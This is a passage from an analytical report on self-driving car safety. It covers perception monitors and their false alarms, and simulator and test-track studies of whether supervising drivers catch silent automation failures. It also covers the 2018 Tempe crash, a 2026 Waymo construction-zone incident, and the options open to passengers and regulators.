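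The interpretation itself is harder to monitor. One method runs several neural networks on the same image and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Another tracks objects over time, since a lorry that disappears from the system's output for half a second is probably still on the road. A monitor can also measure how much an image differs from those used to train the software. Waymo's 2020 report describes how a car can use a stored map to detect that a road has changed, then choose another route and alert the operations centre.

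Each method misses some confident mistakes. Several networks trained on the same pictures may all misread the same cones. A flooded road may look much like the wet roads in the training data. The map comparison works only if the software can recognise the change.

The construction-zone remedy that NHTSA records for Waymo is a safeguard of this general kind. It slows a car down if the car may already be inside a zone. It did not keep cars out of closed lanes that autumn, but it may have made some of those entries less dangerous.

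To judge a perception monitor, we need to know what share of dangerous errors it detects and how often it raises a false alarm. A high detection rate alone would mean little, because a monitor could detect every error by raising an alarm all the time. Zoox's 2026 article gives neither figure for its collision check.

### Why false alarms limit these monitors

Suppose an automated system makes one dangerous perception error per million kilometres. A monitor detects every such error but also raises one false alarm per 10,000 kilometres. Over a million kilometres, it raises one real alarm and 100 false ones, so only about 1 percent of its alarms are real.

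The monitor in this illustration is very accurate. If it checks the road ten times a second and the car averages 36 km/h, it performs ten million checks in 10,000 km and gets one wrong. Most alarms are still false because dangerous errors are rare. A safer driving system increases the share of alarms that are false. If the system improved to one dangerous error per ten million kilometres and the monitor stayed the same, there would be 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

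Whether this is acceptable depends on what the car does after an alarm. Let c be the share of dangerous errors that the monitor detects in time, and q the chance that an unnecessary response causes a crash as serious as the one it is meant to prevent. Per million kilometres, the monitor prevents c crashes and causes 100q, so it improves safety only if

100q < c

Even for a perfect monitor, q must be below 1 percent. Slowing gently on a city street would probably meet that condition, but braking to a halt in fast freeway traffic might not.

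Designers can raise the threshold for an alarm, but the monitor will miss more dangerous errors. If a higher threshold cut the number of false alarms from 100 to 10 and the detection rate from 100 to 60 percent, about 6 percent of alarms would be real, and 40 percent of dangerous errors would trigger no alarm. Designers can also require a warning sign to last half a second before it triggers an alarm. This filters out many brief glitches, but a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres in that time.

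A gentler response is often better. The car can slow down, leave more space, or ask remote assistance staff for advice while it keeps driving. None of these does much harm if the alarm was false, but they are also less likely to prevent a crash if it was real.

Component faults cause less of this trouble because the evidence for them is usually clearer. A strange-looking shadow on the road is usually just a shadow, but a computer that has sent no signal for a tenth of a second almost certainly has a fault.

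### What this means for trust

Health monitoring can turn many component faults into alerted failures, but the people in the car may not hear about all of them. If the second computer takes over as smoothly as Waymo claims, a passenger may notice nothing, which would make the fault a harmless silent failure by the definitions used here. A display could show the fault, but a message about a problem the car has already handled might frighten people more than it helps them.

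Most dangerous silent failures are misjudgements by the software rather than component faults. As an invented example, suppose a system has 100 dangerous component faults and 100 dangerous misjudgements over some distance, and its monitors detect 99 of the faults and 20 of the misjudgements. Of the 81 undetected failures, 80 are misjudgements. Detecting 99.9 percent of component faults instead of 99 percent would only reduce the total to 80.1. The same pattern should hold wherever a company can monitor its parts much better than its software's judgement.

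If the monitoring has high coverage, the absence of fault messages is therefore reasonable evidence that the brakes and computers work, but poor evidence that the system has correctly interpreted the traffic cones ahead. A passenger with calibrated trust would trust the car more to handle a computer failure than an unusual road layout.

When a human driver suddenly collapses, there is no backup driver to take over. If the companies' claims are true, a robotaxi is therefore better protected against losing its driver than a human-driven taxi that cannot stop by itself.

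Human drivers and automated systems are more evenly matched on misjudgement. Most taxi drivers also have nobody to check their interpretation of the road, and the Swedish motorway study gives little reason to think people monitor their own condition well. But people often notice when they are confused and slow down, as Hogan did at the police traffic break. A perception monitor has to make the car similarly cautious when the software encounters something it cannot interpret, without reacting to every shadow.

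## Whether a supervising driver notices a silent failure in time

A car's own checks catch few misjudgements by its software, so in a Level 2 car the supervising driver has to catch the rest. When the car gives no warning, the driver must notice from the road and the car's movement that something is wrong, early enough to correct it.

### A steering error with no warning

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured how quickly people respond to a silent failure in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. Twenty staff and students, aged 25 on average, supervised an automated car on a road three metres wide. In each 15-second trial, the car drove along a short straight and into a bend with a radius of 80 metres, at a constant 8 metres per second (29 km/h). Between five and nine seconds into the trial, the software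 added a constant error to the steering, and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. Participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and pulled a paddle behind it to take control.

The size of the error varied, so some failures were more urgent than others. Mole and colleagues accounted for this by using time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to reach the edge of its lane if nobody corrected the steering. Its value when the failure begins is the time available to the driver, and its value at takeover is the remaining safety margin. The difference between the two is the driver's response time.

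When participants had nothing else to do, the average margin fitted a straight line:

margin at takeover = 0.33 s + 0.36 × (time available when the failure began)

For a failure that would have taken the car out of the lane in 4.7 seconds, the average margin was 0.33 + 0.36 × 4.7, or about 2.0 seconds, so drivers took about 2.7 seconds to notice the drift and take over. The table gives the formula's results for the four failures that each participant experienced repeatedly.

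| Time available (s) | Average response time (s) | Average margin left (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 9.6 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

A slower drift gave drivers more time, but noticing it took almost two-thirds of the extra time. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers add up what they see over time, so a small error has to last longer than a large one before they act.

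Participants did well overall. They never let the car reach the edge before taking over, though they ran off the road afterwards in nine trials (0.25 percent). About one trial in seven ended before they had taken over, mainly because the car was drifting slowly.

In half of the trials, participants also had to listen to a stream of letters, press a button when they heard certain ones and keep count of them. With this extra task, they took over later on average, but this reduced the average margin by only about 0.1 seconds. Their response times were also roughly 10 percent more variable, and their first steering correction was about 12 percent smaller for the same margin.

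The margin varied considerably, with a standard deviation of about 30 percent of its mean, or 0.6 seconds in the 4.7-second case. Roughly one takeover in six in that case would therefore leave less than 1.4 seconds. Differences between drivers accounted for about 35 percent of the variation, and differences between trials by the same driver for about 61 percent. A carmaker that could select only the best supervisors would still face most of this variation, because a driver who responds quickly once may respond slowly the next time.

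Mole and colleagues then used their model to estimate what would happen on real roads. They assumed a driver needs at least half a second of margin to stay in the lane. If a car stopped turning in a typical bend, it would leave its lane after about 1.6 seconds on a rural road at 60 mph (97 km/h), and after about 2.7 seconds on a motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). For a failure that gave drivers 2 seconds before the car left its lane, the model predicted that 1.3 percent of drivers who were only watching would leave the lane, and 4.4 percent of those who were also listening for letters. For failures that gave them more than 4 seconds, the figures were about 0.5 and 1.5 percent.

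### Drivers who expect a failure

Drivers supervising a car on real roads are unlikely to do as well as these participants. Each participant went through 192 trials in about an hour, and the steering went wrong in every trial, although sometimes by a negligible amount. So participants had to judge when to take over but hardly needed to wonder whether the car might fail. There was no traffic and little else to look at, and a 15-second trial is too short for anyone's attention to drift far.

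The simulator did not move or produce vehicle sounds, so participants could not feel or hear the car change direction. This may have made them slower to react than real drivers. Mole and colleagues still regard their predictions as a best case.

Mole and colleagues also estimated how much surprise matters. Earlier research suggests that drivers take about a second longer to respond to their first takeover request. When they added a second to their model, more than 75 percent of failures on the rural and motorway bends ended with the car leaving its lane. In the motorway example, the extra second reduces the average margin given by the formula from 1.3 seconds to 0.3 seconds, less than the half second the driver is assumed to need.

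The predicted 75 percent is very uncertain because it applies results from one kind of takeover to another. But it shows that these drivers kept the car on the road with a second or two to spare, which a brief lapse could use up.

### Looking away from the road

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, spaced the failures out and gave drivers a non-driving-related task (NDRT) to look at. Thirty regular drivers, aged 42 on average, supervised an automated car on a simulated motorway at 70 mph. They each made two drives of about 12 minutes, with six silent failures per drive, usually one to three minutes apart. At each failure, the automation switched off and the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, which was hard to notice. A dashboard symbol also changed, but there was no sound.

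In one drive, participants read words aloud from roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road. In the other, they also searched for upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen and tried to beat a score. They eventually took control after all 360 failures, but in 50 of the 356 cases with complete data, the centre of the car left its lane. This happened in roughly 20 percent of failures in the drive with the arrows (35 cases) and 8 percent in the drive without them (15 cases).

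Louw and colleagues conclude that the arrows slowed drivers' takeovers, but the average takeover times in their text are 1.49 seconds with the arrows and 2.18 seconds without them. The two numbers are presumably swapped. The eye-tracking data support their conclusion. In the ten seconds before a failure, drivers directed about 75 percent of their fixations at the road when they had only the signs to read, and 34 percent when they also had the arrows.

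Drivers responded faster with practice, taking an average of 2.21 seconds to respond to the first failure of a given kind in a drive, 1.71 to the second and 1.57 to the third. The researchers had told them that the automation would fail, so even the first response was probably quicker than it would be on an ordinary commute. But as Louw and colleagues point out, real danger may keep people more alert than a simulator does.

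Taking over quickly did not always keep the car in its lane. Drivers took over faster in curves (1.52 seconds) than on straights (2.41 seconds), probably because they could see the car failing to follow the road. But 32 of the 50 excursions happened in curves, where the car needed more steering and left the lane sooner.

In another simulator experiment, *Silent failure detection in partial automation as a function of visual attentiveness* (Schwarz, Gaspar and colleagues, 2023), drivers answered emails on a phone while supervising a Level 2 system. The automation failed when there was a hazard ahead, and the three drivers who took longest to look up all hit the hazard before they could take control. Their delay came before they had seen anything, so driving skill could not have helped during that time. Three crashes are too few to establish how often this would happen on the road.

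Even drivers who are looking at the road may not respond. Louw and colleagues cite a test-track study by Victor and colleagues in which more than a quarter of drivers hit a stationary car or a garbage bag while looking at it. The drivers had received detailed instructions about the system beforehand. They may have seen the object but expected the car to deal with it, which would be a failure of understanding rather than noticing.

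### Real cars on a test track

Drivers did much worse when researchers moved the experiment to a real car and made the failure a surprise. TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) describes a study with the German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA, in which 36 people rode around a test track in an automated car. The first laps were uneventful. Then, without giving a warning, the car drove over the stop line at a stop sign, drifted slowly into the opposite lane, or swerved to avoid an obstacle that was not there. One group only had to watch the driving and intervene when they thought it necessary. The other worked on a visually demanding task on a tablet.

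To succeed, a driver had to take the right action before the car reached the point of a possible collision. Depending on which of the three mistakes occurred, 24 to 61 percent of the people who were watching failed, as did 58 to 89 percent of those with the tablet. The watching group matters more here because its members were doing what a Level 2 driver is supposed to do.

The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Success was also harder in this study than in the simulator at Leeds, because drivers had to work out what kind of mistake the car was making as well as when to act. At a stop sign, for example, the car fails by not braking, and a driver who waits to see whether it will brake soon has too little distance left to stop.

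In a later study, DEKRA and TU Dresden tested drivers who were allowed to look away from the road. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes 40-minute drives by 49 people who had never used an automated car and believed this one was driving itself. A DEKRA safety driver in the passenger seat was actually steering with a hidden joystick. Participants could read or answer emails, as at Level 3. They first received a takeover request, either with a "sensor malfunction" message or for no apparent reason. Some minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning.

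None of them took control in time. Six took over when the car was already partly in the oncoming lane and just managed to keep it from leaving its own lane completely. Another 40 took over too late or did not react at all. DEKRA does not account for the other three. The drivers' heart rhythms changed little during the drift because, according to DEKRA, most of them had not recognised any danger.

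These results show what happens when a Level 3 system fails to issue the takeover request its user depends on. The participants had no duty to watch, so the results do not show how a conscientious Level 2 driver would perform. Level 2 drivers who read or write messages while the car drives, however, would be in much the same position as the participants.

### How much difference an alert makes

The same drivers did better when the car asked them to take over. They had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average, and only four made no attempt to take control. The request came before the silent drift, so if anything the drivers should have been more suspicious by the time the car drifted. They probably did so much worse then because there was no alert, though noticing a drift and responding to a message are also different tasks.

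Alambeigi and McDonald (2023), in *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, compared silent and alerted failures more directly. In a driving simulator, they varied whether drivers received an alert and how urgent the situation was, in two scenarios. Drivers who received no alert took slightly longer to take over, a difference that Alambeigi and McDonald considered small in practice. But these drivers also came closer to a collision and braked or swerved harder, and those differences were large enough to matter for safety.

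A short delay can do this because the braking a driver needs rises steeply as time runs out. For a car approaching a stationary vehicle:

deceleration needed = speed / (2 × time to collision)

Time to collision is how long the car, at its current speed, would take to hit the vehicle. At 90 km/h (25 metres per second), a driver who brakes with 2 seconds left must slow at 6.3 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is hard braking. With 1.5 seconds left, the driver must slow at 8.3 metres per second squared, which is close to the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road, so a crash is likely.

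Alambeigi and McDonald found that the urgency of the situation mattered more than the alert. This is compatible with the DEKRA result if the simulator drivers were paying more attention to the road, because an alert helps most when the driver would not otherwise look up.

### Reading the car's motion

Without an alert, drivers have to judge from the car's motion whether something is wrong. Song and Shangguan (2024), in *The Moment That The Driver Takes Over*, studied how drivers do this on public roads. The researchers collected 12 hours of YouTube videos and analysed 50 clips from 24 people testing self-driving features, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which requires a supervising driver. They describe four typical reasons for taking over: the car gets too close to the one in front, drives at the wrong speed for the situation, misreads the lanes, or fails to give way to a pedestrian.

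In one clip, a driver in San Francisco turned the wheel in mid-sentence while talking about the economics of car software. He explained that the car had felt a little too close to another one, so he had evidently been monitoring the gap while he talked. In another clip, a Tesla crept through a construction zone and stopped, and the driver pressed the accelerator because he found the car too cautious. A third driver, in Switzerland, braked for a person in a wheelchair when the car did not.

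These drivers predicted where the car's movement would lead and compared that with what they would have done. This comparison can reveal an error before it causes harm, and it requires no knowledge of the software. It works less well when the first sign of an error is that the car does nothing. A driver who sees a pedestrian expects the car to slow down, and has to decide how long to wait for it to do so.

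As an illustration, a driver travelling at 50 km/h might normally start braking 40 metres before a crossing. If the driver waits one second for the car to brake by itself and then needs another second to respond, the car covers about 28 metres. That leaves 12 metres, but even an emergency stop takes about 14 metres. A driver who never waited would avoid this, but would also keep interrupting a car that was about to brake anyway, and would gain little from the automation.

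Sometimes the error develops too quickly for the driver to prevent it. In another clip, the driver was suspicious and watching, and had already said that he was covering the brake, but he corrected the car's path only after it had turned into the oncoming lane.

The clips cannot show what share of errors drivers catch. The people in them were enthusiasts filming a test, and some were trying to finish a trip with "zero takeovers", which gave them a reason to intervene late. They also paid attention because the car was the subject of the video, whereas many owners use these features so they can pay less attention.

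The way a car moves is a better guide to the car's error than to a person's tiredness. A driver who drifts within the lane may be alert, as the Swedish motorway study suggests, but a car that heads for the oncoming lane is wrong whatever the cause.

### Attention over a long drive

The Leeds trials lasted 15 seconds, but a supervising driver may have to watch for an hour while nothing happens. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car, where their only task was to watch the road for hazards. As the drive went on, the share of hazards they detected fell sharply, and they took longer to respond to the ones they did detect.

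Psychologists call this decline a vigilance decrement, and it occurs in other jobs that involve waiting for rare events. The participants were trying to detect hazards and rated the work as demanding and stressful, so laziness does not explain it. Even a driver who follows the manual exactly may therefore get worse at monitoring over a long trip. Supervising also seems to make drivers sleepier, which would add to the problem.

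Complacency is a different weakness, in which people watch less because they trust the automation. This can be reasonable from the driver's point of view, because if a car has handled the last 500 bends, looking down for two seconds on the next one seems to carry almost no risk. Every uneventful trip strengthens that impression, so the better the car drives, the more often its driver is likely to look away.

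Greater reliability can then make the driver and car together less safe. The rate of harm is

harm per km = (dangerous errors per km) × (share of errors the driver fails to correct)

A car that is good but not yet good enough to drive unsupervised may be the hardest to supervise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 km. Its driver has learned to expect these errors and fails to correct only 1 percent of them, so harm occurs once every 100,000 km. A better car makes a dangerous error every 10,000 km, but its driver has relaxed and fails to correct half of them. Harm now occurs once every 20,000 km, five times as often, even though the car makes a tenth as many dangerous errors. A car that made fewer than one dangerous error per 100,000 km would be safer with nobody watching it than the first car is with its driver supervising.

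The experimental evidence for complacency is mixed. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) asked 96 people to monitor several automated displays that were correct 70, 85 or 95 percent of the time. People detected about the same share of failures at every level of reliability, whereas complacency should have made them miss the largest share on the 95 percent display. They did worse mainly when their workload was high.

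This does not rule out complacency in cars. A display that is right 95 percent of the time is wrong often enough that its users remember it can fail, but a driver supervising an automated system may go months without seeing a dangerous error. To test for complacency at that level of reliability, researchers would have to follow drivers long enough for them to stop expecting failures.

Foroughi and colleagues also found that participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, a finding that applies more directly to silent failures. Similarly, both groups of TU Dresden drivers coped with a false alarm but had trouble when an alarm was missing. People have to find a miss unprompted, whereas a false alarm gives them something to check.

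### The 2018 crash in Tempe

In the best-known case of a supervising driver not noticing a failure in time, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system had been driving for about 19 minutes and was approaching at 45 mph (72 km/h) when the pedestrian, a woman with a bicycle, began to cross the road away from any crosswalk.

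The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was a little over 100 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, its design prevented it from braking hard and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

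The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also listed Uber's failure to guard against that complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving, which left the operator as the last safeguard.

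One crash cannot show how often supervisors fail, and the car was an early prototype. But the operator was paid to watch the road, unlike someone driving home from work.

### Trust after a failure

Drivers watch more closely for a while after experiencing a failure. In the DEKRA study, participants spent about 35 percent of the time looking at the traffic and the car's controls during trouble-free automated driving. This rose to about 44 percent in the ten minutes analysed after the takeover request, and to 54 percent after the silent drift. They also reported trusting the system less.

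Paying more attention to a car that has just drifted into the oncoming lane is a step towards calibrated trust. The earlier increase in attention is less clearly one, because drivers responded in much the same way to a groundless request as to one with a "sensor malfunction" message, and their trust ratings did not differ significantly. They seem to have reacted more to the interruption than to what they learned from it about the car, though with about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Ten minutes is also too short to show whether the effect lasts through a month of uneventful driving.

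Errors that drivers correct easily may do little to reduce trust. A man in San Francisco took over because the car was too close to another car, but right afterwards he said it had done pretty well and let it resume driving.

### Alerts, driver monitoring and training

Most of these experiments gave drivers little help. Carmakers could reply that properly trained owners would do better in a modern car with good alerts and a camera that watches the driver.

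Better alerts help little when the system has not detected its own failure. A display that always shows what the system perceives could help drivers notice what it has missed. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. One group saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw its planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each driver faced six silent failures, such as the car failing to detect a pedestrian it was about to hit.

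Drivers took over successfully in about 85 percent of the 218 cases analysed, but the displays had no significant direct effect on their success. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect, in which drivers with a display reported better awareness of the situation, and drivers who reported better awareness succeeded more often. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well remember being more aware than they were. With only 12 people per display, the experiment could also have missed a useful benefit.

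The displays had a clearer effect on trust. Drivers who saw only the planned path rated their trust in the system 16 points higher than drivers with no display, and those who also saw the boxes rated it 21 points higher, on a scale where the average rating was 46. Drivers gave these ratings after events in which the system had failed to deal with a hazard. Such displays could make complacency worse, because they raise trust in a failing system without clearly helping people catch the failure.

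Driver-monitoring cameras should help more, because looking away caused many of the problems in these studies. A camera that detected the Tempe operator's downward gaze and immediately sounded an alarm might have prevented the crash. The car had a camera facing her, but it only recorded video for later review.

The TU Dresden results give a rough idea of how much a camera that monitors drivers can help. If it got every driver with a tablet to put the tablet down and watch the road, they would do as well as the group that was only watching, which still failed 24 to 61 percent of the time. A camera also cannot easily detect mental distraction. The Leeds participants who were listening for letters could keep their eyes on the road, yet in the model they left the lane more than three times as often in a 2-second failure.

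Practice helps too. The drivers in Louw and colleagues' experiment responded 0.6 seconds faster to the third failure than to the first. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what expertise adds. The researchers put eight professionals who train Dutch driving examiners into a simulated Level 3 car in real traffic jams. A hidden person drove, while the professionals sat in the back at a dummy wheel with a live view of the road. They were allowed to look away from the road, but generally kept watching it, stayed physically ready and anticipated conflicts before the system asked them to take over.

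This is encouraging, but the eight participants were among the people most likely to watch a car critically. They used the system briefly and had to think aloud throughout, which makes it hard to stop paying attention. The study also examined takeover requests and voluntary takeovers, not silent failures. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers responded to takeover requests faster than in simulators and became faster over repeated rides, so ordinary drivers may be somewhat better than the simulator studies suggest. In that research, too, the car asked the drivers to take over.

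To test training convincingly, researchers would have to wait until the novelty had worn off. They could train a random half of a group of new owners to recognise silent failures. After everyone had driven normally for six months, they could invite both halves to a test track on a pretext and make the car drift out of its lane. If the trained drivers corrected the drift much more often, the training would have had a lasting benefit rather than just making them more cautious for a few weeks.

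## What a passenger without controls can notice and do

A supervising driver who notices a failure can brake or turn the wheel. Elliot Slade could do neither when he and his fiancée rode in a Waymo from San Mateo to their home in San Francisco on 18 May 2026. This account is his, from interviews and his posts on X.

Slade said that about five minutes into the journey on Highway 101, the car came to a construction zone, tried and failed to merge into another lane, and drove through the cones into the closed lane. In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo as it sped through construction*, he said the car then sped up for roughly 20 seconds, and he put its speed at 70 mph (113 km/h). He could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance. *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (Johns, 2026) reports that a highway patrol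 car chased them, with shouts of "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the freeway and pulled over in a residential neighbourhood.

At a steady 70 mph, a car covers about 630 metres in 20 seconds. Slade's car would have covered less if it was still accelerating for much of that time, for example about 400 metres if it sped up evenly from 20 mph. He was estimating both the time and the speed while he feared for his life. The Washington Times (2026) identifies him as a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars covered by the recall that followed. Waymo's filing with NHTSA gives no speeds but confirms that seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes that day.

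Slade managed three of the four steps a person needs to prevent harm. The signs were in plain view and he noticed them. He took a little longer to understand them, because when the car first struggled to merge, he assumed it would pull over and they would be safe. Once it sped up, he understood the danger but could not act on it. "You can't jump into the seat," he told CBS News. "No one was picking up." Because the last of the four probabilities was at or near zero, paying attention could not protect him. The danger ended when the car left the freeway.

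### Was a remote operator involved?

Some reports of the ride claim that a Waymo employee intervened remotely. Slade was less certain in his own post, which Guessing Headlights reproduces. He wrote that "a remote operator or something came on board" just before the trouble and told the passengers to keep their seat belts on. Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying* says that an operator "reportedly intervened". SFist (2026) went further, stating that an operator had taken over the vehicle. Neither article cites evidence beyond Slade's posts.

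There is a more ordinary explanation for the voice. Under the passenger safety plan in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which Waymo submitted to its California regulator, Rider Support agents may speak to passengers about seat belts through the car's speakers. The car can also play an automatic reminder. Rider Support, which looks after passengers, is separate from Remote Assistance, the team that advises the car.

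Remote Assistance could still have played a part. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that its staff answer requests from cars that need help, including in construction zones. Waymo (2024) says they can propose a path, which the car then evaluates. A car that could not merge might well have requested help. In its recall filing, Waymo blamed the driving system and did not mention any remote advice in these events.

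In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman (2026) accuses Waymo of dodging questions about what its remote staff do. He quotes a help page on which Waymo claims that it "doesn’t operate any of its cars remotely". The safety plan makes an exception for Event Response agents, who handle disruptive incidents and can move a car themselves in very limited circumstances, such as from a freeway lane onto the shoulder. Because they can move it only very slowly and over a very short distance, this exception could not account for a car at highway speed.

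A person or a recording probably spoke to the couple. Remote staff may have advised the car about the merge, but nothing published supports the claim that a person took over the driving. Waymo's records of the car's requests and the staff's replies would settle the question.

### What the road and the screen reveal

The view through the windows is the most useful thing a passenger has. It is immediate and does not depend on the car's software, so a passenger can see cones that the software has missed. But the passenger has to be looking, and Deng and He found that people treat robotaxis as semi-private spaces for personal activities, which is part of the appeal. A passenger who looks up from a phone may need several seconds to work out what the car is doing, and Slade's emergency lasted about 20 seconds. His case was also unusually easy to judge because there were flashing lights and a police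 car, which few failures involve.

Passengers can also look at a screen in the car. Waymo's screen shows the arrival time, details of the destination and instructions if something interrupts the trip. Screens in automated cars often show a simplified picture of the road too, with the vehicles and people the system has detected.

The car's display and its planning software both use the list of objects that the sensing software has detected. If a pedestrian is missing from that list, the screen doesn't show them and the car doesn't brake for them, so the screen alone cannot alert anyone to the error.

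Someone who watches the road as well can compare the two views, as the table shows.

| Through the window | On the screen | What the passenger can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Cones | Cones | The car has detected them, but may still respond wrongly |
| Cones | No cones | The car may have missed them, or the screen may not show cones |
| No cones | Cones | The car may have made a mistake, or the passenger may have missed them |
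| No cones | No cones | Probably a clear road, unless both have missed something |

The second row is the valuable one, but it is ambiguous because designers leave things off the screen to keep it readable. As an invented example, suppose that of 100,000 objects a passenger can see over many trips, the car misses one and the screen leaves out another 1,000 that the car has detected. Only about one in 1,000 mismatches would then reveal a real error, and a passenger would soon learn to ignore mismatches. The comparison would work better if the screen always showed the objects that matter most, such as people and lane closures.

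The first row can mislead too. One of Waymo's two explanations for the Bay Area events was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. If so, a screen could have shown every cone correctly while the car drove between them. A line showing the car's planned path would help, because a passenger could see the line enter the closed lane before the car did. At 70 mph, a line covering the next three seconds would give about 94 metres of notice.

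Blind passengers can't make the comparison. Waymo offers them an audio setting that explains, for example, why the car is yielding. The setting provides part of what the blind participants in the Australian focus groups wanted, but it can explain only hazards that the car has detected.

### Better-calibrated trust, or just more of it?

Most studies of passenger displays measure whether people feel safer or more trusting, including the experiments on richer communication and written explanations that Deng and He cite. Feeling safe is good if the passenger is actually safe, but on Highway 101, an explanation that kept Slade calm would have made his trust less accurate.

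Other researchers have asked what passengers want. Lim and colleagues tested a pretend robotaxi with nine people, who expected the screen to show essential information about the trip and the state of the car. They also wanted to use their voices and to get out easily in an emergency. Yoo and colleagues looked for what makes passengers anxious and proposed features including direction guidance, speed control and an emergency stop. Both teams used a human driver to imitate the automated system. Deng and He point out that this method cannot faithfully reproduce how a real robotaxi drives. It also leaves out natural perception failures, so researchers have to stage such failures to test whether a screen reveals them.

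Wang and colleagues staged failures in a simulator, but for supervising drivers rather than passengers. Their displays had a clearer effect on trust than on takeovers, and passengers may well respond the same way.

To test whether a display improves calibration, researchers would need to give passengers both good and bad driving and compare their trust after each. Suppose that without a display, passengers rate their trust at 60 out of 100 after a good ride and 50 after a dangerous one. If a display raises the ratings to 75 and 65, it has made passengers more trusting but no better at telling the rides apart. If the ratings become 75 and 35, the display has helped passengers tell them apart. Averaging trust over all rides would hide this difference, and the average could even be higher for the worse display.

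An indicator of uncertainty, such as a light that turns from green to amber when the software's confidence in its detections falls, is the display most likely to lower trust at the right time. Deng and He do not describe any passenger study that tested one. To work, it would first need software with accurate confidence estimates. About 1 percent of the detections made with 99 percent confidence should be wrong, and developers can check this by comparing the detections with what was really on the road.

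The light would have the same limits as the car's own perception monitors, which miss mistakes made with high confidence and raise false alarms. If it turned amber for four out of ten dangerous errors, a passenger who relied on it would be wrongly reassured during the other six. A passenger can also do little about an amber light except worry, like the woman in Shanghai who saw "sensor lost". It makes more sense for the car to act on the information first and tell passengers what it is doing.

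### Asking the car to stop

Passengers in a Waymo can press a "Pull over" button on the screen or in the app. The car confirms the request with a message and a sound, and tells them it is looking for a safe spot. According to Waymo, the car takes account of parking laws, the road type on its map, free space at the kerb, other road users and possible congestion. Passengers can also cancel the request.

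The button is a sensible way to end a trip early, but it is not an emergency brake. Waymo's plan doesn't say how long the car typically takes to stop after a passenger presses it. On a city street, the next free space may be around the corner. On a freeway, the car may have to reach an exit, which takes 32 seconds at 70 mph if the exit is a kilometre away.

The button also depends on the system that may be failing. The software must interpret the road correctly to choose a safe spot. When Slade's car entered the construction zone, the software had either misinterpreted the road or failed to act on a correct interpretation. Slade doesn't mention the button in his interviews with CBS News or the San Francisco television station KGO. If he had pressed it, the car might have slowed sooner, or it might have looked for the same exit it eventually took.

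A passenger may not have thought about what to do in an emergency. Waymo plays its safety video automatically on a rider's first trip, which could be months before a regular city user first rides on a freeway. A friend who joins a later trip may never see the video. Deng and He's interviewees in China were unsure what to do in an emergency.

Waymo's current Jaguars have a steering wheel, but the company tells riders not to touch it, the gear shift or the sensors. The rule is reasonable, since an untrained passenger who reached over from the back seat at 70 mph could easily cause a crash. But it means every permitted way of stopping the car depends on the driving software or Waymo's staff.

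### Calling for help

The screen also has a button for calling Rider Support, which is available day and night. Waymo says it typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels almost 1.9 kilometres in that time, three times as far as Slade's car could have gone in the 20 seconds it was speeding up. Waymo could have met its usual response time even if nobody answered him during those 20 seconds.

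The agent who answers receives live information about the trip, but still has to listen to a frightened passenger and decide what is wrong. Waymo's plan describes agents ending a trip, for example after an assault, so that the car pulls over somewhere safe. The car then has to make the same search for a safe spot. Passengers may also see an on-screen prompt for reporting an urgent need, and the app lets them dial 911, though police were already behind Slade's car and could not make it stop.

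When a Waymo car detects a possible collision or another interruption, it immediately notifies Waymo's staff, who can check on the passengers and look through the car's cameras. In a silent failure, the car detects nothing and sends no alert, so a passenger's call may be the first report of the problem. The plan's section on adverse events covers interrupted trips, assaults, medical emergencies, dangers outside the car, tampering and lost property, but it has no separate entry for a passenger who reports that the car itself is driving dangerously.

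California regulates this service through its Public Utilities Commission, which oversees paid passenger trips, and *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) sets out the requirements. An operator must let passengers contact it during the ride and must ensure that they receive "a timely and complete response", but the requirement doesn't specify a response time in seconds. Commission staff asked Waymo for more information about protecting riders during major operational disruptions, and the company replied on 15 May, three days before Slade's ride. The Commission approved Waymo's plan on 14 August. Its staff checked the plan against the Commission's rules, while the DMV is responsible for how safely the cars drive, so a passenger trapped in a badly driven car needs both kinds of oversight to work at once.

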